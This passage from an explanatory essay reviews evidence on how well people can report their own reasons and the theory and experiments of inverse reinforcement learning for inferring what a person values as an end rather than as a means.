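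Asking people to explain a preference can change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who had not. According to JoVE's teaching guide to the experiment, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the students who only tasted the jams had preferences very similar to the experts'. The researchers thought that analysis had drawn the other students' attention to noticeable but unimportant features. In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, those who analysed their reasons also agreed less with expert opinion than those who did not.

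The experiment gives good evidence that analysis changed the students' preferences, but much weaker evidence that it made those preferences worse, because experts are an odd standard for personal taste in jam. A student who likes very sweet jam isn't mistaken just because a trained taster prefers something sharper. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that one could argue the new attitudes are better informed and less impulsive.

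They also say the change is most likely when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, or when a reason against their first attitude happens to come to mind. Alice is therefore more likely to talk herself into a new opinion about an unfamiliar vegetable than about one she has eaten since childhood. An interviewer could guard against this by recording her choice before asking for her reasons, then offering the same choice again afterwards. If she switches, her reasons may explain the new choice better than the old one.

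### Judgements that outlast their reasons

A laddering interview may end because the person has no further reason to give. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, deliberately brought students to that point by rebutting their reasons for a moral judgement. About 30 students heard a story about a brother and sister, both in college, who have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer answered objections about inbreeding by pointing to the contraception, and objections about emotional harm by pointing out that the siblings felt closer. The share of students who found the act acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%, a change of about four people. Many of those who still objected said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong.

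Jonathan Haidt thinks a flash of revulsion produced the judgement and the students came up with their reasons afterwards. They may instead have valued avoiding incest for its own sake, and so had no further reason to give. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt described some participants as puzzled and flustered, but others as "comfortably dumbfounded", saying with full poise that it was just wrong. Someone who had really reached the end of their reasons might sound like that. Both interpretations could be true of the same student, who might hold a terminal value against incest and still make up an argument about inbreeding because the interviewer seemed to expect one.

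The interviewer in effect applied the counterfactual test by removing the act's consequences to see whether the judgement changed. But this works only if the students believed there were no consequences. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. The average was about 25 for the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that nobody would experience bad consequences.

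Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. The interviewer told these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their judgement, but the average number of reasons they endorsed from a list of five fell from about 2 to 0.3. During the interview, 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt that it was wrong. They seemed dumbfounded, but all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the researchers asked about this mismatch, most said they had felt pressure to answer as if there were no harm, or had assumed that they were supposed to. A laddering interviewer could easily conclude that such people had no further reasons, when they had only stopped mentioning one they still held.

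Even someone who accepts that no harm resulted may object to the risk the siblings took, just as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, gave 238 people a version of the story about first cousins. Those who thought harm had been more likely also tended to judge the act more wrong (a correlation of 0.64). People who disapprove of an act may simply assume that it is dangerous, which could explain the correlation. In a second experiment, disgust predicted disapproval better than perceived risk did (0.80 against 0.61). But in a later experiment, drawing people's attention to harms that could have occurred made their judgements harsher, so the risk was probably at least part of the reason.

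Royzman and colleagues also tried to count the students who truly had no reason. Students qualified only if they believed that the siblings' behaviour in the story was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Of 53 students, 14 met both conditions, and four of those had disapproved of the behaviour. After the researchers questioned these four about the inconsistency, only one still disapproved without resolving it.

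Many of the 53 students had written that incest is simply wrong, and these students were more likely to say that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. This is consistent with their objection being terminal. But when the researchers asked students who held that view of moral norms for a further reason, about 71% of the reasons they gave appealed to bad consequences for people in general. Those answers, if accurate, mean that the students valued even the norm as a means. But the students may have made them up because a researcher had asked, so the norm may still have been an end. Asking "why" again would not settle this, because the students could make up the next answer too.

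McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, make a similar objection to how Royzman and colleagues counted reasons. People who endorse a reason when a researcher offers it may not have based their judgement on it. McHugh and colleagues therefore also required people to mention the reason themselves and, in a second study, to apply it consistently to other cases. Few people met all three requirements for reasons based on harm, and the researchers again found evidence of dumbfounding. They add that Royzman and colleagues' follow-up interviews put pressure on students to sound consistent, which may be why the number of dumbfounded students fell from four to one. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, put the rate of false exclusions at 50% under Royzman and colleagues' criteria and below 10% under the newer ones.

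The newer criteria could be wrong in the opposite direction, because someone may hold a reason without being able to put it into words, or may apply it inconsistently, as people do with most principles. Dumbfounding therefore seems to exist but to be much less common than the original figure of 68%, with the exact rate depending on what counts as having a reason.

*Just wrong?* also proposes that people may learn to treat a taboo act as wrong by doing so repeatedly, without ever discussing why. This explanation requires neither a hidden reason nor a terminal value. The judgement then resembles a habit, like a professor turning towards the usual door. If Alice says that eating horse meat is just wrong, it would be sensible for an assistant not to serve it to her, even though it can't tell from her words whether she is expressing a habit, an end or a reason she can't articulate.

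### Where people's reports are accurate

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a person's report depends on what a researcher asks for and when. People can report fairly accurately what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task or report immediately afterwards. They are less reliable when a researcher asks for causes they never attended to, because they have to infer the answer. By this standard, Alice is a better source when she thinks aloud in the supermarket than in a laddering interview, where the interviewer keeps asking for reasons.

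The strongest recent evidence for introspection comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and in the third they were real films. The participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights that they estimated from the choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is

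$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the home's score on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is how much that attribute matters to the person.

Only about 40% of people chose in this way. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting only which option was better on each attribute. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full formula, so they probably misjudged how well people understood their own choices. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of the shortcuts, and used whichever model best described each person's choices.

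The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without the people who used a single attribute, whose task was easy because they only had to name it. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

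People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their whole method, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although nobody had paid the choosers for accuracy. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which is evidence against the possibility that the choosers relied on memories of similar decisions instead of introspection.

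This result may not conflict with that of Nisbett and Bellows, because the experiments measured different things. Morris and colleagues estimated each person's own weights, so people could benefit from knowing their own peculiarities. They also listed every relevant attribute in a table and told people beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers had no such list, and one would probably not have included position. Real choices seldom come in tables, and people may weigh attributes differently when signing a lease than when choosing an imaginary home.

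Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' measures, including questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had, reliably predicted who would do well. An assistant therefore can't find out by asking Alice whether she is a good judge of her own reasons. It would have to compare her reports with her choices, as Morris and colleagues did.

### How far to trust each answer

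Suppose Alice has just chosen between several meals and an interviewer asks which features mattered to her. If the menu described each meal by its taste, price and healthiness, the evidence supports putting considerable trust in her answer. Her answer would be less reliable about influences that weren't on the menu, such as the waiter's enthusiasm. If she chose vegetables and says she cared about healthiness and hardly at all about taste, she probably chose them for her health. But the weight she gives to healthiness includes everything she expects health to lead to, so even a perfectly accurate answer would not show whether she wants health for its own sake.

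If the interviewer asks why healthiness matters and Alice says that it gives her energy, she is claiming both that she believes health gives her energy and that this belief affected her choice. These experiments give little reason to doubt the first claim, but the second is much less certain. Morris and colleagues did not ask people why an attribute mattered, so their high correlations don't support the second claim. The interviewer should treat it as a reasonable guess until someone changes Alice's belief and sees whether her choices change.

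Alice's answer deserves the least trust when the interviewer asks whether she would still want healthiness if it led to nothing else, because she has to predict how she would feel in a situation she has never been in. Nisbett and Wilson found that such predictions went wrong in much the same way as people's explanations of their past behavior. They cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Other people who were told about these experiments predicted that the presence of bystanders would not affect their own behavior. Alice may also be unable to set aside the consequences of health, just as Royzman and colleagues' students could not set aside the harm. The interviewer should at least ask whether she finds the imagined situation believable.

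None of these experiments used a laddering interview, so they don't show how often people confabulate in one. Reynolds and Gutman described a check that comes close, which found that people were poor at recognising which rung of their ladder best matched their preferences. For a more direct test, researchers could combine laddering with Morris and colleagues' method. They could hold laddering interviews with people about their meals, then have them choose between meals that vary independently in taste, price and healthiness, and see whether the attributes at the bottom of their ladders match the weights in their choices. To test the interviewer's influence, they could read back one altered rung and see whether people corrected it or explained it as if it were their own. Higher rungs would be harder to test, because researchers can vary how healthy a meal is but not what Alice's health leads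 to.

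## What behaviour can reveal in theory

An assistant that distrusts Alice's explanations could work only from what she does. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a computer infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. The observer knows how actions change the environment, assumes the observed behaviour is optimal, and has to find a reward function that would make it so.

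A reward function gives each state only its worth in itself, so an observer who recovered Alice's reward function would know what she values as an end, and could work out from the dynamics what she values as a means. Her reward function is identifiable if the data would single it out. Researchers have studied identifiability in the most favourable case, where the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly what every action leads to. An assistant with a few weeks of data on Alice's dinners can't do better than that ideal observer.

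### Why many reward functions fit

A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any behaviour. Every policy then yields the same total reward, so whatever Alice does is as good as the alternatives.

Ng and Russell also described all the other reward functions that fit, in a theorem that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ holds the probabilities if the person takes action $a$ instead. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

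$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value function of the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that the person's choice always lead to states with at least as much value as the states that $a$ leads to. Behaviour limits the possible rewards only through these comparisons of value. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition because every comparison is a tie.

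Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every state's reward, never changes what the person does in any environment. Amin and Singh compare rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars, and they treat rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But behaviour therefore can't show which level of reward counts as zero. It might show that Alice gets more from ice cream than from vegetables, but not that she gets anything from vegetables, unless somebody first decides what counts as neutral.

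Even a choice as simple as what to eat for dinner can fail to show whether Alice values vegetables as an end or as a means. Let $x$ be the reward she gets from eating vegetables and $y$ the later reward she gets through better health, and let ice cream be worth 2 as before. If she always chooses vegetables, the observer learns only that $x + y \ge 2$. This is true both if she eats them for her health, with $x = -1$ and $y = 5$, and if she likes them, with $x = 4$ and $y = 0$.

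Her occasional lapses would tell the observer more. Many IRL methods assume that people are noisily optimal, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In a common version of this model, the probability that Alice chooses vegetables is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x + y - 2)}}$$

which is about 88% for both Alices. An observer who knew how noisy her choices were could work back from 88% to $x + y = 4$, but still couldn't divide the 4 between taste and health.

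Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), show that the same thing happens in general. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. A noisy policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state, and these turn out to be the value function. The observer can pick any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit the behaviour:

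$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, $T$ is the dynamics and $\lambda$ is the amount of noise. To find a state's value as an end, the observer has to subtract its value as a means, but the behaviour does not determine that amount. Cao and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of rewards, calling the separation of immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL.

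### Moving reward from an end to a means

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell, describes a particular way to change rewards without changing the best behaviour, which researchers call potential shaping. It starts by giving each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

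Suppose each state has a potential, a number added to the person's reward when they enter the state and subtracted when they leave it. Over a whole path, these additions and subtractions cancel, except for the potential of the state where the path began. The person can't change where they began, so the ranking of their options stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of addition to the reward can change which behaviour is best in some environment.

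Suppose A leads to B and B leads to C, where the path ends. For Alice, A could be planning dinner, B eating vegetables and C being healthy. Entering C gives a reward of 10, entering B gives nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let the potential $\Phi$ be 9 at B and zero elsewhere.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entering B from A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 |
| Entering C from B | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = 1 |
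| Total from A | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 9 |

Both versions of the reward are worth 9 from A, and under either one Alice should go to C instead of stopping on the way and gaining nothing. But under the shaped reward, vegetables are her main end and health is a small bonus. Setting the potential at B to 10, B's full value, would leave no reward on health.

A direct path from A to C might also become available, such as a tablet with the same benefits as vegetables. The observer has never seen Alice take this path, so it has to guess the reward. A natural guess is that the reward depends only on the state she enters, however she gets there.

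| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from A to C | 10 | 1 |
| From A through B to C | 9 | 9 |

Alice should take the tablet, but an assistant with the learned reward would send her through the vegetables. This lowers her actual reward by only 1 here because the detour is short and the vegetables aren't unpleasant.

Potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment, provided that someone applies it to every step, including steps nobody has taken yet. Applied to the new path, the formula gives a reward of $10 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 10$, so the shaped reward would favour the tablet too. But the observer can't apply it without knowing the true reward. The observer has only the values 8.1 for entering B and 1 for entering C, and can't tell from Alice's behaviour that most of the 8.1 was reward for her later health, counted early.

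### What unlimited observation would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which reward functions remain possible after unlimited observation of a person's behaviour. The answer depends on how the person behaves.

If a person acts optimally, any reward function with the same best actions as their true one fits their behaviour. This assumes that the person sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. The assumption helps to exclude zero reward, under which all actions are equally good and Alice would therefore sometimes choose ice cream. Without the assumption, zero reward fits any behaviour.

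If the person is noisily optimal, fewer reward functions fit their behaviour, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward they lose by making it. Potential shaping still leaves the behaviour unchanged, and so does moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. If Alice's vegetables sometimes improve her health and sometimes do nothing, her choices show the average reward of eating them, but not how much of it comes from each outcome.

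These ambiguities are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Every reward function that fits Alice's behaviour has the same best policy there, so an assistant that cooks for her can use any of them. Treating vegetables as an end does her no harm while they remain the best way for her to stay healthy. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds that noisily optimal behaviour is enough to rank every policy in that environment. Perfectly optimal behaviour usually doesn't reveal the full ranking, so if the shop has run out of vegetables, an assistant that has only seen Alice's first choice may not know her second.

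Once the dynamics change, the error in the learned reward may have no limit. Suppose vegetables improve Alice's health half the time, and her behaviour shows an average reward of 4 for eating them. The invented numbers below give two ways to reach that average.

| | True reward | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| If her health improves | 8 | −516 |
| If it doesn't | 0 | 524 |
| Average at a 50% chance of improvement | 4 | 4 |
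| Average at a 60% chance of improvement | 4.8 | −100 |

An assistant that had learned the reward in the last column would judge a slightly healthier vegetable to be disastrous. With other numbers, the average at 60% could take any value. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is possible for every action whose results have changed, however slightly.

The example also shows that the result is weak as a practical warning, since nobody would believe that Alice gets −516 from better health. If the observer limits how large rewards can be, a small change in the dynamics can cause only a limited error. The result also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. If rewards depend only on the present state and action, an observer who knows the dynamics can no longer shift reward between outcomes. But potential shaping often remains possible, and all of it does when the dynamics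 are deterministic. Potential shaping can move most of Alice's reward from health to vegetables without absurd numbers. Cutting a means-end link is also a large change in the dynamics, so limiting the size of rewards gives little protection in that case, where it matters most.

A change in the person's patience can cause similar errors. Skalse proves that an observer who can't rule out potential shaping can't guarantee the right behaviour under a different discount factor, unless the person's actions make no difference to what happens next. In the example with A, B and C, suppose that Alice can also leave A for an immediate reward of 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to B is worth 9 under both the true and shaped rewards, so she should go there. With a discount factor of 0.5, going to B is worth only 5 under the true reward, so she should take the 7. But the shaped reward counts most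 of the later benefit at the first step, where it isn't discounted. Going to B is therefore still worth $8.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 8.6$ under the shaped reward, and the assistant would send her there.

### Watching the same person under different dynamics

If an observer can't tell a person's means from their ends in one environment, they can watch the same person in another. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze. From every square, an agent takes the shortest route to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square called y and go through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the journey. Its routes are the same in both cases. When the experimenter moves the walls, the new routes reveal that y is rewarding in itself. In a third maze, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

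Amin and Singh also prove that an experimenter who could set the dynamics freely would need few experiments. The experimenter first offers the agent pairs of states, and lets it either stay in one for ever or switch to the other. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's reward. Because each experiment can test many states at once, fewer than 30 experiments would measure every reward in a world of 1,000 states to within 1% of the full range.

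This is an extreme form of the counterfactual test. A state that the agent never leaves leads to nothing else, so it cannot be valuable as a means to anything else. But no experimenter can arrange for Alice to be healthy forever without also living longer or having more energy. Amin and Singh consider this much control over the environment unrealistic, and they also study an experimenter who can choose only from a limited set of environments.

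Under other assumptions, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues assume that the person is noisily optimal, with a known amount of noise, and has the same reward function in both environments. The observer knows the dynamics of each environment and how often the person takes each action in each state. If the two environments differ enough, either in their dynamics or in the person's discount factor, the behaviour determines the reward function up to an additive constant.

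Alice's dinner shows how this works. Let $h$ be the strength of the link between vegetables and health, so that choosing vegetables is worth $x + hy$ to her. At full strength, $h = 1$, both Alices value vegetables at 4. If a study halves the benefit, the Alice who eats for her health values them at $-1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 1.5$, while the Alice who likes them still values them at 4. The observer now has two equations for two unknowns, and can solve for both:

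$$x + y = 4, \qquad x + 0.5y = 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = -1,\; y = 5$$

The link doesn't have to break completely, and few links in people's lives do. But its strength must differ between environments. If only the price of ice cream changes, the strength is still 1, and the observer learns nothing new about how to divide the 4.

The difference also has to be large enough to measure. If $h$ falls only from 1 to 0.9, the value for the first Alice falls from 4 to 3.5. An error of 0.2 in the estimate of 3.5 would change the estimates of $x$ and $y$ by 2 each, which could make it look as if she enjoys vegetables. Cao and colleagues likewise note that when their theorem is applied to real data, the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small measurement errors don't cause large errors in the answer.

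*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test of whether two environments differ enough for behaviour in them to determine the reward up to a constant. The test combines the dynamics and discount factors of both environments into one matrix. With $|S|$ states, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, is $2|S| - 1$. The test needs no behavioural data, so a researcher could check a planned experiment before anyone takes part. It is less dependable when the researcher has only estimated the dynamics, because small errors can change the rank.

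They also found a case in which no number of environments is enough. Some variables change independently of what the person does and of the rest of the situation, as the weather and the stock market roughly do. Alice may be happier on sunny days, but if she can't affect the weather, this part of her reward is the same whatever she does, so it doesn't influence her choices. This doesn't matter for an assistant that can't affect the weather either. But a more capable assistant might be able to change things that Alice never could, and her behaviour would give it no evidence about whether she wanted them changed.

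However, an observer may not need the full reward function. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour in two environments is enough to find the best policy in a particular third one. Under those conditions, an assistant that only needs to know what Alice would eat if the health link failed could leave open other questions about her ends.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to observe when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method first tries every available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and affect behaviour elsewhere. They prove that the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the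 number of rounds of observation, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. The proof assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, such as taste and healthiness. An assistant using this approach with Alice would look for occasions when the least understood link had changed.

All these results assume that the person knows the dynamics. Suppose a study shows that vegetables do nothing for health, but Alice hasn't heard about it. The observer sets $h = 0$ and sees her choose vegetables as often as before. It concludes that $x = 4$ and that she likes them, although her true $x$ is −1. Watching her longer would only make it more confident. It could avoid the mistake by considering what she believes, but it would then have to infer both her beliefs and her rewards from the same choices.

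### When the planner is unknown

False beliefs are only one way in which people fall short of optimal behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming how well a person pursues their ends. They use the term "planner" for the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

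Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. Three of the pairs of planner and reward function that fit a given behaviour are especially simple.

| Supposed reward function | Supposed planner | What this would mean for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
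| 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the largest immediate reward | Everything she does is an end in itself |
| −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the smallest immediate reward | She always does what she least wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner greedy if it always takes the action with the largest immediate reward. Modelling a person this way is the extreme case of mistaking means for ends, because a planner that never looks ahead does nothing as a means to something later. If Alice walks to the shop, buys spinach, washes it and eats it, all four acts count as ends. Her behaviour also counts as perfect, because every act gets the highest reward available. An assistant that relied on this model would therefore never offer her a shortcut or correct a false belief.

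Some practical methods come close to this account. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume the person is myopic. In their formula, setting the value $v(s)$ to zero in every state leaves $f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The reward for an action then depends only on how often the person takes it, so whatever Alice does most in a given situation counts as what she wants most there.

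When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits Alice must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. A program that reproduces her behaviour needs only a few more lines to reward her for doing whatever it predicts and to add a greedy planner. The greedy account is therefore about as short as any account that fits her behaviour can be.

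A sensible account of Alice's behaviour probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods. A sensible account would need to quantify this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite account. If Alice wants health and pursues it fairly well, her behaviour fits equally well with wanting illness and pursuing it fairly badly, and this second account takes only a few more symbols to write.

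Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in their argument. They prove that the degenerate accounts are nearly as short as possible, at least in programming languages that can express basic operations briefly. But they only conjecture that every sensible account is longer, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". Part of their evidence is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. The conjecture seems likely, but even if it were false, the observer would still need a way to choose between the sensible account and its opposite.

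Armstrong and Mindermann add that watching the person in more environments need not solve this problem. Suppose Alice switches to ice cream after learning that vegetables do nothing for her health. A greedy planner with an unchanged reward function wouldn't switch, because it would choose the same food in the same state. But it could switch if the state also recorded whether vegetables are healthy. Alice would then have one end when they are and a different end when they aren't. An observer can reject this account only by assuming that her ends stay the same when the dynamics change. That assumption is reasonable, and the counterfactual test relies on it too, but her behaviour alone doesn't prove it.

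### Which assumptions would be enough

People judge what others want every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable want or a rational choice.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing Alice in two suitable environments is enough to determine her rewards up to a constant, if she is noisily optimal, her noise level is known and her rewards stay the same. But people also make systematic mistakes. If Alice buys biscuits whenever she shops hungry and always regrets it, then under these assumptions her repeated purchases count as strong evidence that she wants biscuits. Villin and colleagues prove a result that allows for suboptimal behaviour, with extra error proportional to how far the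 person falls short of optimal. This is reassuring if Alice makes only small mistakes, but she most needs an assistant to understand her ends when her mistakes harm her most.

A more realistic option is to describe particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer their strength together with the rewards. Another is to start from a noisily optimal planner and let it adapt to the data. Researchers can also learn the planner from tasks where they already know the reward. For example, they could watch Alice play games for money, then use what they learn about her planning to interpret her meals. This avoids having to infer the planner and the reward at the same time, but it assumes that she plans dinner the same way she plans her moves in a game. That is doubtful if she pays more attention when money is at stake, or cooks mostly from habit.

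An observer can also restrict the reward function instead of the planner. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward becomes easier to identify if it must be a weighted sum of a few given features. If the features were, say, taste, health and cost, the observer could no longer use "whatever Alice does" as a reward, so the greedy account would usually fail to fit. But like Rokeach's fixed lists, this one can't include everything a person wants. If Alice eats vegetables because they remind her of her grandmother's garden, the observer would have to attribute her choice to taste or health.

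Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision, as well as at what they decide. In their example, a poker player has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money, and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to please him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. An observer who could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner would know that she wanted the money.

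In a computer program, this would be as easy as reading the code, provided the variable names meant what they seemed to mean. Nobody can read a human brain that way, but an observer could partially substitute for it by recording whether she looked at her cards or at Bob, or by asking her to think aloud while she decided.

These assumptions can be useful without being exactly true. Skalse argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, because a complete one would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology. The practical questions are how much error a method can tolerate before it misclassifies a means as an end, and whether it works well enough with real people to be worth using.

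## How well inverse reinforcement learning has recovered ends

Researchers usually test IRL on simulated experts. They write a reward function, train a program to collect that reward, and give the IRL method only the program's behaviour. Because they know the true reward, they can compare the learned reward with it exactly. They can also change the environment and see whether the learned reward still leads to good behaviour, as it should if the method has distinguished ends from means. A real person's reward function is unknown, so tests with people rely on weaker comparisons.

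### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to learn rewards that survive a change in the dynamics. It trains two programs against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other tries to tell that behaviour from the expert's by giving each step a score:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

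Here $g$ is the learned reward, which is restricted to depend only on the state. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can account for a state's instrumental value. Fu and colleagues prove that, if the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to a constant.

The earlier example, in which planning dinner (A) leads to eating vegetables (B) and then to health (C), shows why the restriction helps. Suppose Alice can also give up at A or B, which is worth nothing, and that going on from B is worth 10. If she is noisily optimal, she gives up at B only about once in 22,000 times. A reward of 8.1 for vegetables and 1 for health can match this, but only with a penalty of 9 for giving up at B and none for giving up at A. If rewards depend only on the state she reaches,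 the penalty must be the same in both places. With no penalty and a reward of only 1 for health, she would give up at B about 27% of the time, and an observer would soon see that she gives up far less often than that.

The proof requires enough of these forks to connect every state with every other. It also rules out some things people care about. For example, a tennis player who wants to win without cheating cares how the score came about, and a description of the final state may leave that out.

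Fu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a dot had to reach a target in a maze. The expert always went round a wall on the left, and the researchers then changed the maze so that the only way round was on the right. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. These are the average scores over five runs in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where higher is better:

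| What the researchers carried over to the changed task | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward that depends only on the state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned reward that may also depend on the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| A copy of the expert's behaviour | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the restricted reward did almost as well as the true one. It was also the only learned reward that got the damaged ant to crawl forwards on its hind legs, but the ant scored only 41% of what it could with the true reward.

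When the task stayed the same, copying the expert worked about as well as learning a reward. On the undamaged ant, the copy scored 1,359 and the unrestricted reward 1,239. Matching an expert's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the expert's ends. On another unchanged running task, restricting the reward cut the score from 1,840 to 892, perhaps because the true reward there depended partly on actions.

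### Choosing where to watch

Fu and colleagues' method learns from the expert's demonstrations in a single environment, while Villin and colleagues' method chooses which environments to use. To measure how much this choice helps, Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls and three goal squares with different rewards. Choosing the most informative maze each time reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. This result came from a version that skips the initial pass through the mazes, which the proof of the method's accuracy requires. The version that includes this pass caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

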